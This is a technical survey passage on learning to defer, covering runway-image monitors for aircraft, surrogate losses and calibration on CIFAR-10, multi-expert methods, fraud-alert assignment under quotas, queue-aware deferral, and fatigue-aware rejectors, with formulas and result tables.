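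Dario and colleagues then artificially corrupted the images. Heavy fog raised the network's error rate only to 29%, but the image-property monitor rejected about 95% of the foggy images. A medium level of frosted blur raised the error rate to 39%, but the monitor rejected only 19% of images and missed most of the errors. The monitor responded to how unusual an image looked, which poorly predicted whether the network would make an error. They chose simple monitors to illustrate each type, so better ones may well improve on these figures. They concluded that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

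Daedalean's monitor has less evidence from flight. The company flew eighteen test approaches in Florida in March 2021 with out-of-distribution detection switched off, because the detector was unfinished. On one approach, the system fixed on a spot outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. Balduzzi and colleagues say that the later version easily recognises this case and gives no guidance.

### What the scores leave out about the pilot

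Every score described here is calculated from an image and a network's weights, so none contains information about the pilot. The display would go blank at the same threshold whether the pilot had been watching the runway or following the guidance on the screen. EASA covers the crew in separate human-factors objectives.

The safety assessment fills the gap with an assumption, as the certification of the A330 did. Balduzzi and colleagues rate a loss of guidance as "minor" because the pilot can land by looking out of the window. They rate wrong guidance without a warning as "major" because they expect the pilot to notice and correct the approach. The same fault is "catastrophic" in a version that lands the aircraft itself. EASA is more cautious about the advisory version and considers that its failures could be as severe as "hazardous".

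Relying on the pilot is more reasonable here than it was over the Atlantic, because the pilot is already flying, in daylight, with the runway normally in view. On the evening test flight, the FAA's pilots could see a runway that the system had failed to detect. But a pilot who loses the guidance closer to the runway has less time to respond. At 68 knots, the aircraft reaches the runway in 106 seconds from 2 nautical miles out and in 16 seconds from 0.3 nautical miles. Some of the valid images that Daedalean's monitor wrongly rejected were taken very close to the runway.

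## Image labelling: how learning to defer is trained

The runway monitors scored the image and the network but not the pilot. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how likely the human is to be right. Most research on how to train it has used the much simpler task of naming the object in a small photograph. The usual dataset is CIFAR-10, on which Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested their guarantee. It contains 60,000 photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cat, horse and ship.

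Some experiments simulate the human with a program that, for example, always labels five of the classes correctly and guesses on the rest. Others use CIFAR-10H, which holds fifty crowdworkers' labels for each of the 10,000 test photographs. Researchers can draw one of the fifty at random and treat it as the human's answer. Answers drawn this way are right about 95.2% of the time overall, with 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses.

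### The loss and the optimal rule

Each training example consists of an image x, its true class y and the human's answer m. The system has a classifier h and a rejector r, where r(x) = 1 means that the image goes to the human and r(x) = 0 means that the model answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the loss of the whole system as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

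Here E is the average over all images, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. For each image, L counts a mistake only if it is made by whichever of the two answers, the model or the human, so L is the error rate of the pair.

Minimising this loss one image at a time gives the rule already applied to the clerk's scans. If p is the probability of the likeliest class and q = P(m = y | x) is the human's chance of being right on this image, the model errs with probability 1 − p and the human with probability 1 − q. The rule is therefore

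defer if q ≥ p.

Take three photographs, with invented probabilities:

| Photograph | p, model's likeliest class | q, human right | Who answers | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship on open water | 0.99 (ship) | 0.97 | model | 0.01 |
| Cat in deep shadow | 0.55 (cat) | 0.90 | human | 0.10 |
| Blurred deer | 0.48 (deer) | 0.35 | model | 0.52 |

Together, the model and the human make an expected 0.63 errors, compared with 0.98 for the model alone and 0.78 for the human alone. The model labels the blurred deer itself, although its label is probably wrong, because most people would mistake the deer for a horse.

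In practice, the true p and q are unknown. Training has to estimate them, or at least determine which is larger, from examples that record only whether the human was right or wrong.

### Why training cannot use this loss directly

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how the loss, L, would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers it. But a slight move almost never changes L. Suppose the network scores the shadowed cat at 0.55 for "cat" and 0.50 for deferring. Raising the deferral score to 0.51 doesn't change the decision, so the loss stays the same. The loss changes only when the two scores swap order, and then it jumps. Everywhere else the gradient is zero, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the weights.

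Other search methods face a more basic computational limit. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied the simplest case in *Who Should Predict?*, where the classifier and the rejector each use one straight boundary to divide the data and some such pair makes no errors. Linear programming can quickly find an error-free boundary for a classifier alone. For the pair, they proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result even slightly better than coin-flipping, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

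The proof uses a human who always answers "no". The system then outputs "yes" only where the rejector does not defer and the classifier outputs "yes", which is the region on the correct side of both boundaries. Finding two boundaries from examples of that region was already known to be hard. An exact solver can still handle moderately sized problems. In one test with 1,000 examples, its error rate was 11.2%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method and a lowest achievable rate of 7.5%.

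### An eleventh class

The usual way round the problem is to minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the original. Mozannar and Sontag gave the network an eleventh output for "defer" alongside the ten classes. Write s for the eleven softmax outputs. The surrogate for one training example is

−log s_y − 1{m = y} · log s_defer

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it falls as the output for the true class rises. The second term applies only if the human was right, and it falls as the output for deferring rises. If the human was wrong, the example trains the network as it would train a normal classifier.

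To see why this leads to the right rule, average the loss over many images that look like x. The true class is k in a share P(y = k | x) of them, and the human is right in a share q, so the average is

−Σ_k P(y = k | x) · log s_k − q · log s_defer

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to 1 + q, while the outputs must add up to 1. An expression of this form is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the weights:

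s_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + q)  and  s_defer = q / (1 + q)

Both have the same denominator, so comparing the outputs gives the same result as comparing q with p. For the three photographs, a perfectly trained network would give:

| Photograph | Output for likeliest class | Output for "defer" | Larger output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship on open water | 0.503 | 0.492 | ship |
| Cat in deep shadow | 0.289 | 0.474 | defer |
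| Blurred deer | 0.356 | 0.259 | deer |

A surrogate is consistent if minimising it also minimises the original loss. Mozannar and Sontag introduced the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer with more than two classes. They also showed that the loss Madras and colleagues used is not consistent when extended to several classes. However, consistency assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any function.

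### The first results

Mozannar and Sontag first tested simulated humans who knew some of the ten classes perfectly and guessed on the others. They deliberately used a weakened network, which was 90.5% accurate on its own. They mainly compared their surrogate with a "confidence" method, which trains one network to classify and another to predict when the human will be right, then defers if the human seems more likely to be right than the classifier. The human and network together were about one percentage point more accurate on average with the surrogate. The gap was much wider with only 2,000 training images and a human who knew five classes, at 70.1% against 62.3%. One likely reason is that the surrogate requires training only one network.

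In this test, the loss adapted from Madras and colleagues produced a system that never deferred. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the human's loss stayed constant, so answering always seemed better than deferring.

For the test with real labels, Mozannar and Sontag had no human data for the 50,000 training photographs, because CIFAR-10H covers only the 10,000 test photographs. They trained a network on half of the test photographs to predict when the human errs, and used its predictions in place of the missing data. They kept the other half for testing.

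| Method | Accuracy of the pair | Coverage | Model's accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with "defer" class | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Confidence method | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The composite human alone scored about 95.2%, so the confidence method was no more accurate than asking a person every time. The surrogate gained about one percentage point over the human alone, but still sent nearly half the images to the human. Its figures imply that the human was right on about 93% of those images, compared with about 95% overall, so the model was deferring on images that people also found harder.

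### Estimates of the human above 100%

A network trained with this surrogate can make good decisions while giving a meaningless estimate of how often the human is right. Solving s_defer = q / (1 + q) for q, the probability that the human is right, gives the estimate s_defer / (1 − s_defer). s_defer should therefore be at most 0.5, its value when the human is always right. But softmax allows any value up to 1, and an output of 0.6 implies that the human is right 150% of the time.

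*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) tested this with a simulated human who was right 75% of the time on five CIFAR-10 classes and 20% on the other five. The network's estimate of the human's accuracy was above 100% for 39.4% of the test images. Even with those estimates capped at 100%, the estimated accuracy differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points (the calibration error).

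Their fix replaces the single softmax with eleven separate yes-or-no predictions, one for each of the ten classes and one for whether the human will be right. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), turns each raw score g into a probability between 0 and 1. This one-vs-all loss is also consistent. It reduced the calibration error to 3.0 points, and the pair was about as accurate as before or slightly better. The drawback is that the class probabilities no longer have to add up to one.

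Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) proved in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the problem affects any consistent surrogate of this type that treats "defer" as another class, so they argued that softmax was not the cause. The ten class probabilities must add up to one, but the human's accuracy is a separate number that can be high or low whatever those probabilities are. Their version keeps softmax for the classes and estimates the human's accuracy with a separate function that stays between 0 and 1.

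Whether calibration matters depends on how the estimate of the human's chance of being right is used. If it is used only to choose who answers, an estimate of 150% does no harm as long as the human is the better choice. But a hospital that used it to decide which deferred cases need a second opinion would skip cases it should check. Verma and Nalisnick tested both methods on photographs of skin lesions, with a simulated doctor who was 74% accurate. The original surrogate far too often estimated the doctor's risk of error as close to zero, while the one-vs-all version's estimates were much closer to the true risks.

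### When the network cannot fit everything

Consistency guarantees little about a network that is too small for its task. For example, a human might be perfect on the larger of two groups of images, while the model can draw only one straight boundary. A boundary fitted to all the images may classify neither group well. The best combination of classifier and rejector would send the larger group to the human and use the boundary for the smaller one. The main argument for training the two together is that the classifier can specialise in this way.

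Training with the surrogate that has a "defer" class doesn't reliably produce that solution. When Mozannar and Sontag tried it on simulated groups of this kind, it did no better than training two models separately. It gained 6.4 points only when they switched off the classification term for every example the human got right, and that change removes the guarantee of consistency.

If the human is right about an image and the network puts its entire output on "defer", the decision is correct, but the output for the true class is zero, so the −log s_y term in the loss is infinite. The loss on such an image is lowest, at 1.39, when the network splits its output equally between deferring and the true class. Training therefore keeps pushing the classifier to fit images that the human will label.

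Mozannar and colleagues changed the loss to

−2 · log( s_y + 1{m = y} · s_defer )

When the human is right, this is zero if the two outputs add up to one, however the total is split between them. The loss has realizable consistency, which means that if the network can represent a pair that makes no errors, minimising the loss finds such a pair. The two older surrogates lack this property. However, the new loss can have several local minima, so gradient descent might in principle stop at a poor one.

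They could not determine whether their loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense, which has to hold even when no error-free pair exists. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is.

The benchmark in *Who Should Predict?* compares these losses with two simple methods. The table gives the accuracy of the model and human together on four of its tests. ImageNet-16H is a small set of photographs in 16 classes with added noise, and its column shows results for the noisiest version.

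| Method | Artificial data with an error-free linear pair | CIFAR-10, simulated human perfect on five classes | CIFAR-10H | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Madras and colleagues | 99.2% | 55.0% | 95.3% | 60.4% |
| "Defer" class | 89.1% | 78.5% | 96.0% | 70.7% |
| One-vs-all | 91.8% | 78.6% | 96.3% | 73.2% |
| Realizable-consistent loss | 97.9% | 79.5% | 96.9% | 75.5% |
| Separate models, compared | 91.8% | 62.1% | 96.8% | 74.3% |
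| Model's confidence only | 88.2% | 74.7% | 96.6% | 75.6% |

The differences are large on data designed to produce them but small on data from real people. In the last two columns, a rule that uses only the model's confidence does about as well as the best surrogate. Simulated humans have sharp boundaries between what they know and what they don't. Real annotators' mistakes are probably harder to predict from the image, so modelling the human helps less. Mozannar and colleagues recommend starting with the simple comparison of two separate models.

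### Training in two stages

That simple comparison is a form of two-stage training, in which engineers first train the classifier and then fit a rejector around it. This suits an organisation that already has a working model. It also avoids the problem Leitão described, in which a jointly trained classifier becomes useless for advising people on the cases it passes on. However, the classifier cannot specialise under two-stage training.

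Theorists have extended consistency guarantees to this setting, though Mao, Mohri and Zhong note that the original two-stage losses are realizable-consistent only if the cost of deferring is constant, and not if it depends on the human's errors. Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, still favour joint training. They argue that separate training wastes labelled examples, because each classifier is trained on the whole dataset but then has to classify only part of it. Their losses train several classifiers, all of them models, together with the rule that chooses between them, whereas training with a human expert can change only the classifier and the rejector.

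### Charging for a deferral

A person's time costs money, so a designer may want to add a charge c to every deferral. The optimal rule then defers only if q exceeds p by at least c. Building the charge into the surrogate can make the classifier much worse, a problem researchers call underfitting.

The cause lies in the general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, which weights each option by the highest cost of any option minus its own cost. Suppose c = 0.1 and the human is wrong. Deferring costs 1.1, a wrong class costs 1 and the true class costs 0, so the true class gets a weight of 1.1, deferring gets 0 and each wrong class gets 0.1. The wrong classes have a combined weight of 0.9 when there are ten classes, but 9.9 when there are 100, so 90% of the training signal on that example then goes to wrong answers. The loss remains consistent because the true class still has the largest single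 weight, but the network needs far more data to learn which class that is.

Researchers had found ways round this problem by 2024. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Narasimhan and colleagues corrected for the charge after training, and that some of Liu's team later designed a loss without the extra weights. The problem seemed not to arise when there was no charge.

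### Why adding experts can hurt

Many organisations have several people who could take a case. The optimal rule is then to find the expert most likely to be right on the image, and defer to that person if their chance of being right is at least p. Adding an expert can never lower the best accuracy the team can achieve, because the rule never has to defer to the new expert.

Liu and colleagues found that adding experts can nevertheless make the trained team worse, even with no charge for deferring. The standard surrogate gives each expert an output and adds a term for every expert who was right. The ideal output for a class then becomes

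s_k = P(y = k | x) / (1 + A)

where A is the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. For the shadowed cat, suppose the model's probabilities are 0.55 for cat and 0.40 for dog. With one expert who is right 90% of the time, the ideal outputs are 0.289 and 0.211, a gap of 0.079. With eight such experts, A is 7.2 and the outputs shrink to 0.067 and 0.049, a gap of 0.018. The order is still correct, but the network has to learn a much smaller difference from the same noisy examples.

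Their remedy, PiCCE, adds a term for only one expert per example, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. A then shrinks to the probability that at least one expert is right, which can't exceed 1 however many experts there are. The table compares the error rates of the whole team. The experts for the dog images are simulated, each with its own group of breeds, while the MiceBone and Chaoyang image sets have labels from real experts.

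| Images | Number of experts | Standard surrogate | PiCCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dog experts | 4 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet, dog experts | 20 | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| MiceBone | 2 | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| MiceBone | 8 | 16.7% | 13.4% |
| Chaoyang | 2 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Chaoyang | 8 | 3.4% | 2.0% |

With the dog experts, the error rate rose even more under the one-vs-all loss, from 45.8% with four experts to 66.6% with twenty. PiCCE prevented most of the increase in errors with either loss, though in the softmax version shown in the table, the Chaoyang team still did worse with eight experts than with two.

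*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) adds a second explanation for the damage. In the standard surrogate, an image that six of eight experts get right has seven terms in its loss, one for the class and six for the experts, so it influences the network about seven times as strongly as in ordinary training. Images that nearly all the experts get right are mostly easy, so training gives too much weight to easy images and too little to difficult ones, where the choice of who answers matters most.

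They also found a fault in PiCCE. Because all the outputs share one softmax, raising one expert's output lowers the others, including those of experts who were also right. An expert who starts slightly ahead therefore tends to stay ahead. In a simulation with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on images that other experts could also handle, while their own method nearly always did.

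That method gives up the shared softmax altogether. It uses one softmax for the classes and a separate sigmoid for each expert, and trains them with

−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [ t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j) ]

Here p_y is the probability of the true class, J is the number of experts, and λ sets how much weight the experts get overall. For expert j, u_j is the estimated chance that the expert is right, and t_j is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. After training, the system compares the largest class probability with the largest u_j. A new expert adds a separate term and does not directly affect the scores for the classes or the other experts.

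On CIFAR-10, with 32 simulated experts who largely duplicated one another, the new method's team was 91.9% accurate. The classifier alone reached 90.8%, PiCCE 85.9% and the several-expert version of Cao and colleagues' loss 78.3%. On CIFAR-10H, with up to 20 real annotators, the new method again had the most accurate team at every team size. The accuracy of the classifier trained with Cao and colleagues' loss fell from 89% with five annotators to 47% with twenty.

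These results favour the separate design, but in the CIFAR-10 test it gained only about one point over using no experts. The design also resembles the confidence method that Mozannar and Sontag tried to beat in 2020. A classifier and a predictor of human correctness are trained side by side, usually sharing some layers, and the system then compares their outputs to decide whether to defer. The loss does not encourage the classifier to specialise in what the humans find hard, although that specialisation was the original reason for training the two parts together.

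### What goes into the estimate of the human

All these methods estimate the human's accuracy, q, from the record of past answers. If people were usually right on similar images, q is high. The surrogates differ in how well they estimate q from this record, but none of them adds information about the person who will receive the next image.

The loss treats a deferred image as if the human answered it immediately. Mozannar and Sontag allow an extra penalty for deferring, which can vary with the image but not with the number of images already waiting. The method of Mozannar and colleagues can cap the share of images that go to the human, which they justify by the human's limited time. But the cap applies to an average, so a system could stay within it over a day and still send fifty images in one minute.

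The human's quality is also constant, which Mou and colleagues observed is true of most work on deferral. *Who Should Predict?*, for example, describes the human as "a fixed predictor". Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues say their work does not cover experts who change or become unavailable.

The method also assumes that being asked to label an image doesn't change a person's accuracy. Researchers estimate q from images that people labelled in a steady run, then apply it to the images that the rejector selects. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that this selection can alter accuracy. The information shown with each case could alter it too. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, note that the standard method treats each expert's information as fixed. Their system chooses both an expert and a source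 of extra information for that expert, such as a retrieved text passage, and weighs the expected benefit against a known fee.

These assumptions are mostly harmless for labelling photographs. They matter more for a self-driving car that passes control to the human only when it expects the human to drive better, which is the example Verma and Nalisnick use to introduce the method. Data on how well people drive a winding road would normally come from people who were already driving when they reached it, but the rule would apply that data even to someone who has just looked up from a phone.

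## Fraud analysts and radiologists: deferral under limited capacity and fatigue

The standard loss for learning to defer does not account for the human's workload or fatigue, so it does not suit a bank's fraud team or a hospital's radiology department, where a few specialists face more work than they can do well. Since 2024, researchers have built workload caps, queues and fatigue into the deferral rule, but have tested these additions almost entirely on simulated people.

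### Sharing out fraud alerts

When a bank screens applications for new accounts, a model flags the suspicious ones and analysts decide whether to accept or reject each one. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system that divides these alerts between a classifier and a team of analysts. It accounts for unequal costs of error and a limit on each analyst's workload.

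In their main setting, accepting a fraudulent application costs about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. If a missed fraud costs 1, a wrongful rejection costs about 0.057. For an application with probability P of being fraudulent, the expected cost is P if it is accepted and 0.057 × (1 − P) if it is rejected. Rejecting is cheaper when P is above 0.057/1.057, or about 5.4%. An analyst who rejects nine honest applicants for every fraudster may therefore be doing the job well, despite scoring poorly on a simple count of errors.

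DeCCaF uses one model to estimate the probability of fraud and another to estimate how likely each analyst is to judge a given alert correctly. The second model covers the whole team and takes the analyst's identity as an input, so it can learn from ordinary records, in which only one analyst saw each alert. Most earlier methods for several experts needed every expert's answer on every training case. Training for both models weights each example by the cost of getting it wrong.

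A solver then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once. Write P_ia for the estimated chance that decision-maker a gets alert i right, and let A_ia be 1 if the alert goes to a and 0 otherwise. The solver searches for the assignment that maximises

Σ_i Σ_a P_ia · A_ia

subject to two conditions: each alert goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each analyst stays within a quota for the batch. A batch covers a fixed period such as a day, because a workload that balances over a month can still be impossible on a particular Monday.

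Assigning alerts together can give a better result than handling them one at a time. Suppose two analysts, Ana and Ben, can each take one more alert, and their chances of judging the alerts correctly are as follows:

| Alert | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

A rule that takes the alerts in order sends alert 1 to Ana, which leaves alert 2 for Ben and gives 1.55 expected correct decisions. Sending alert 1 to Ben and alert 2 to Ana gives 1.80. However, the solver's assignment may not be the cheapest one available. The cost weights affect only the training of the two models, and the sum above counts every alert equally, even though a mistake on a probable fraud costs far more on average than a mistake on a probable honest applicant.

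Alves and colleagues had no large public record of several analysts' decisions, so they simulated nine analysts whose chance of error depended on the application's details and the screening model's score. They required each analyst and the classifier to take about a tenth of the alerts, which fixed coverage at roughly 10%. The table gives the average weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud counts as 1. The one-vs-all method passes an alert to the next-best analyst when the best one has no capacity left.

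| Honest applications flagged | Cost of a missed fraud relative to a wrongful rejection | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 times | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 times | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 times | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
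| 15% | 3.5 times | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4%, close to the average gap between the last two columns. The benefit depends on how well the system predicts the analysts' errors. When a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrongful rejection, the system's estimates were worse than chance at distinguishing each analyst's right decisions from wrong ones. In the first row of the table, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs. It did better in the fourth row, probably because it chose well which alerts to leave to the classifier.

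The quotas are an input to the solver, so a manager can change them each morning without retraining anything. This is one reason Alves and colleagues train the classifier separately from the model of the analysts. If two analysts call in sick, a jointly trained classifier has to decide cases it never specialised in.

### When each deferral delays the next

A daily quota does not control when work arrives. Fifty alerts in ten minutes may fit within the quota, but most will have to wait, and every further deferral makes the wait longer.

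Lykouris and Weng studied this problem in content moderation, where software decides which posts need human review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes their algorithm, which trains its classifier while running, decides which posts to admit to review, and schedules the reviewers' work. The algorithm receives a post's correct label only after a reviewer has finished reviewing it. Lykouris and Weng compared their algorithm with a benchmark based on average rates of arrival and review, in which admitted posts never wait.

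Saketos and colleagues compare theirs with the best possible policy facing the same queue. In their model, a language model answers a stream of questions, and the system either shows each answer to the user or sends the question to human experts. A wrong answer costs c_e, a review costs c_exp, and each question in the queue costs c_hold for every round that it waits. If b questions are already waiting, the best rule is

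defer if h < 1 − M(b)/c_e

where h is the probability that the language model's answer is right and M(b) is the full cost of adding one more question to the queue. With c_e = 1 this is Chow's rule, except that the fixed rejection cost c has become a cost that rises with the backlog.

For the last question of the day, after which the experts clear whatever is left, the cost works out as

M(b) = c_exp + c_hold · (b + 1 − μ)/μ

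where μ is the probability that the experts finish a question in any one round. Saketos and colleagues used c_e = 1, c_exp = 0.25, c_hold = 0.03 and μ = 0.35 in their main experiments. Those values give:

| Questions already waiting | Cost of one more deferral | Defer if the answer's chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.82 | 18% |

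The system sends an answer with a 60% chance of being right to an expert when the queue is empty, but gives it to the user unchecked when two questions are waiting. Earlier in the day, the deferral threshold for an empty queue is at most 69%, because a deferral may also delay questions that haven't arrived yet.

The system has to learn h from the experts' reviews. If the language model looks reliable at some confidence level because of early luck, the system stops deferring those questions and never gets the reviews that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious lower estimate of h, which rises as reviews accumulate. Where the system has few reviews, it defers more and so learns faster, although the queue still limits how many questions it can send.

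They tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions, using simulated queues and small language models that answered each question 20 times. They used the share of answers that agreed as the confidence score. On the medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, the two main models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A policy that treated the agreement score as a probability incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning policy. When reviews were slow, methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse than those that allowed for it.

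The experts in this model are always right and work at a rate that doesn't depend on the backlog. Real reviewers might hurry when the queue is long or get worse as the day goes on, and either would change the value of a deferral.

### Fatigue as a running count

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* presents a method called FALCON, which makes the human's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled. Write n for that number. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines:

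w(n) = w_0 + (w_peak − w_0) · (n/n_1)²  if n ≤ n_1

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp(k(n − n_2)))  if n > n_1

The human starts at accuracy w_0 and reaches w_peak after n_1 cases. Accuracy then falls towards w_base, with the steepest part of the decline at n_2 cases, and k sets how sudden the decline is. One of the published examples starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. Over a session of 200 cases, its settings give:

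| Cases already handled | Chance that the human is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 98% |
| 75 | 85% |
| 100 | 72% |
| 150 | 70% |

The count goes up by one whenever the system defers and stays the same when the model answers. Each deferral therefore affects the human's accuracy on later cases, so it is no longer best to choose whoever is more likely to be right on each case separately. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time on the first case deferred to them and 70% on the second, and the model has a 90% chance of being right on case A and 50% on case B. The standard rule defers A, because 95% is more than 90%, and then defers B to a person who is now less accurate, for 1.65 expected correct answers. Letting the model answer A and deferring only B, while the person is still fresh, gives 1.85.

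FALCON learns to plan ahead in this way through reinforcement learning. Its policy sees the current image and the count, chooses who answers, and receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The designer also sets a lower limit d_l and an upper limit d_u on the share of cases that go to the human. If J_r is the expected reward and J_c the expected share deferred, training maximises

J_r − λ_u · max(0, J_c − d_u) − λ_l · max(0, d_l − J_c)

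The penalty λ_u grows while the policy defers too much, and λ_l grows while it defers too little. Limits of 0.55 and 0.65, for instance, produce a coverage of about 40%. Each training session uses a new fatigue curve with randomly drawn settings, so the policy does not depend on one person's fatigue pattern.

FALCON's developers tested it on four image datasets and measured accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage. It beat the best of four earlier methods by between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, they also trained and tested every method on three particular fatigue patterns:

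| Simulated human | Best earlier method | FALCON |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate throughout | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Tires gradually | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Tires quickly | 67.4% | 72.4% |

The advantage grows with fatigue, as we would expect if the policy is using the count. Extra memory alone does not explain the advantage. When the developers added a similar memory to a standard method without the new training, accuracy improved at high coverage but fell at low coverage.

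These results show that FALCON can exploit a fatigue curve when one exists, but the simulated humans follow the same formula in training and testing, and they are as likely to misread an easy image as a hard one. The test closest to real behaviour used a curve that Cowley and Gale published in 1997, in which mammogram readers correctly recalled 78% of cases at first and 66% after 100 consecutive readings. FALCON outperformed the other methods on that curve too, but the experts in the test were simulated and labelled images of colon tissue rather than mammograms.

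The count never falls during a session, even after a break or an hour in which the model handles every case. It resets to zero at the start of the next session, regardless of how much the person has slept. FALCON can therefore limit the cases it sends to a tired person, but the count provides no basis for suggesting a rest. Every case also adds the same amount of fatigue, although a difficult scan probably tires a radiologist more than a clear one.

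### Following the expert's recent record

Mou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network as the rejector instead of choosing a fatigue formula in advance. The network carries a summary of earlier cases forward through the sequence. At each step, it receives the current image and a signal showing whether the human's last checked answer was right, then compares outputs in the usual way to decide whether to defer. They also tried a simpler version that has no record of the human's answers but has a separate "defer" output for each position in the session.

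To find realistic patterns, Mou and colleagues examined the 2,571 crowdworkers behind CIFAR-10H, each of whom had labelled 200 photographs in a row. Only 18 were more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. They chose three of the 18 and trained the system with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time in the same way. Annotator 454, who passed only six of ten attention checks, was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much less accurate. Annotator 1004 fell to about 15% accuracy for a short stretch and recovered. Annotator 54 declined later in the session and partly recovered.

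The table gives the accuracy of the model and the simulated human together.

| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no record of answers | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Both new versions kept more images for the model when the annotator was doing badly. But the last row shows that the record of right and wrong answers added little, at most 0.36 points. The network had mainly learned when in the session each annotator tended to fail, which a fixed timetable could capture without the record. The record helped somewhat more when an annotator departed from the usual pattern. When annotator 454's accuracy unexpectedly fell by 15 points for five steps, the record added 0.58 points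 during those steps.

Mou and colleagues then replaced the simulated answers with the annotators' actual ones. The recurrent network's advantage over the standard method was 3.8 points for annotator 454, 1.8 for annotator 1004 and 0.8 for annotator 54, though the last difference could be due to chance. This is better evidence than simulation alone, because real people find some photographs harder than others. But the accuracy curves used in training came from the same 200 answers, so this test cannot show whether annotator 454 would lose concentration at the same point on another day.

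The chest X-ray test used simulated radiologists whose accuracy varied over the week. The pattern came from a 2021 study by Vosshenrich and colleagues, who compared 117,402 preliminary reports by trainee radiologists with the final versions reviewed by senior staff. The two versions became less similar over each day, except for a recovery around midday that was weaker late in the week. Mou and colleagues rescaled this pattern to the accuracy of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%, and found the changes too small to affect who should answer. They therefore doubled the differences between days and multiplied those within a day by three or six, which gave the simulated radiologists accuracies from about 50% to 100%.

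With these exaggerated experts, the recurrent network raised the AUROC (1 is perfect) of the human and model together from 0.792 to 0.836, averaged over 14 medical findings. For a pattern based on emergency work, it rose from 0.774 to 0.806. Mou and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, and it does not estimate what a hospital would gain.

The exaggeration was needed because fatigue changes the best decision only when it changes whether the human or the model is more likely to be right. If the model has a 75% chance of reading an X-ray correctly and a radiologist's chance falls from 90% to 80% during the day, she should still read it at the end of her shift. A policy that accounts for fatigue is useful mainly when the human and the model are close in accuracy, or when the human's accuracy falls steeply.

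### Noticing that the expert has recovered

A system that relies on recent answers can have outdated information about a person it now rarely asks. Suppose a radiologist misreads two scans before lunch and the system begins to send most cases to the model. She comes back rested, but her last recorded outcome is still an error, and with so few new deferrals her record may not improve for hours. Mou and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback.

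Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, built such occasional checks into their method. Their system learns while it runs, from a pool of experts whose membership and accuracy can change. After each case it receives feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. To keep learning about the others, it sometimes picks at random from all the available options, but less often as time passes.

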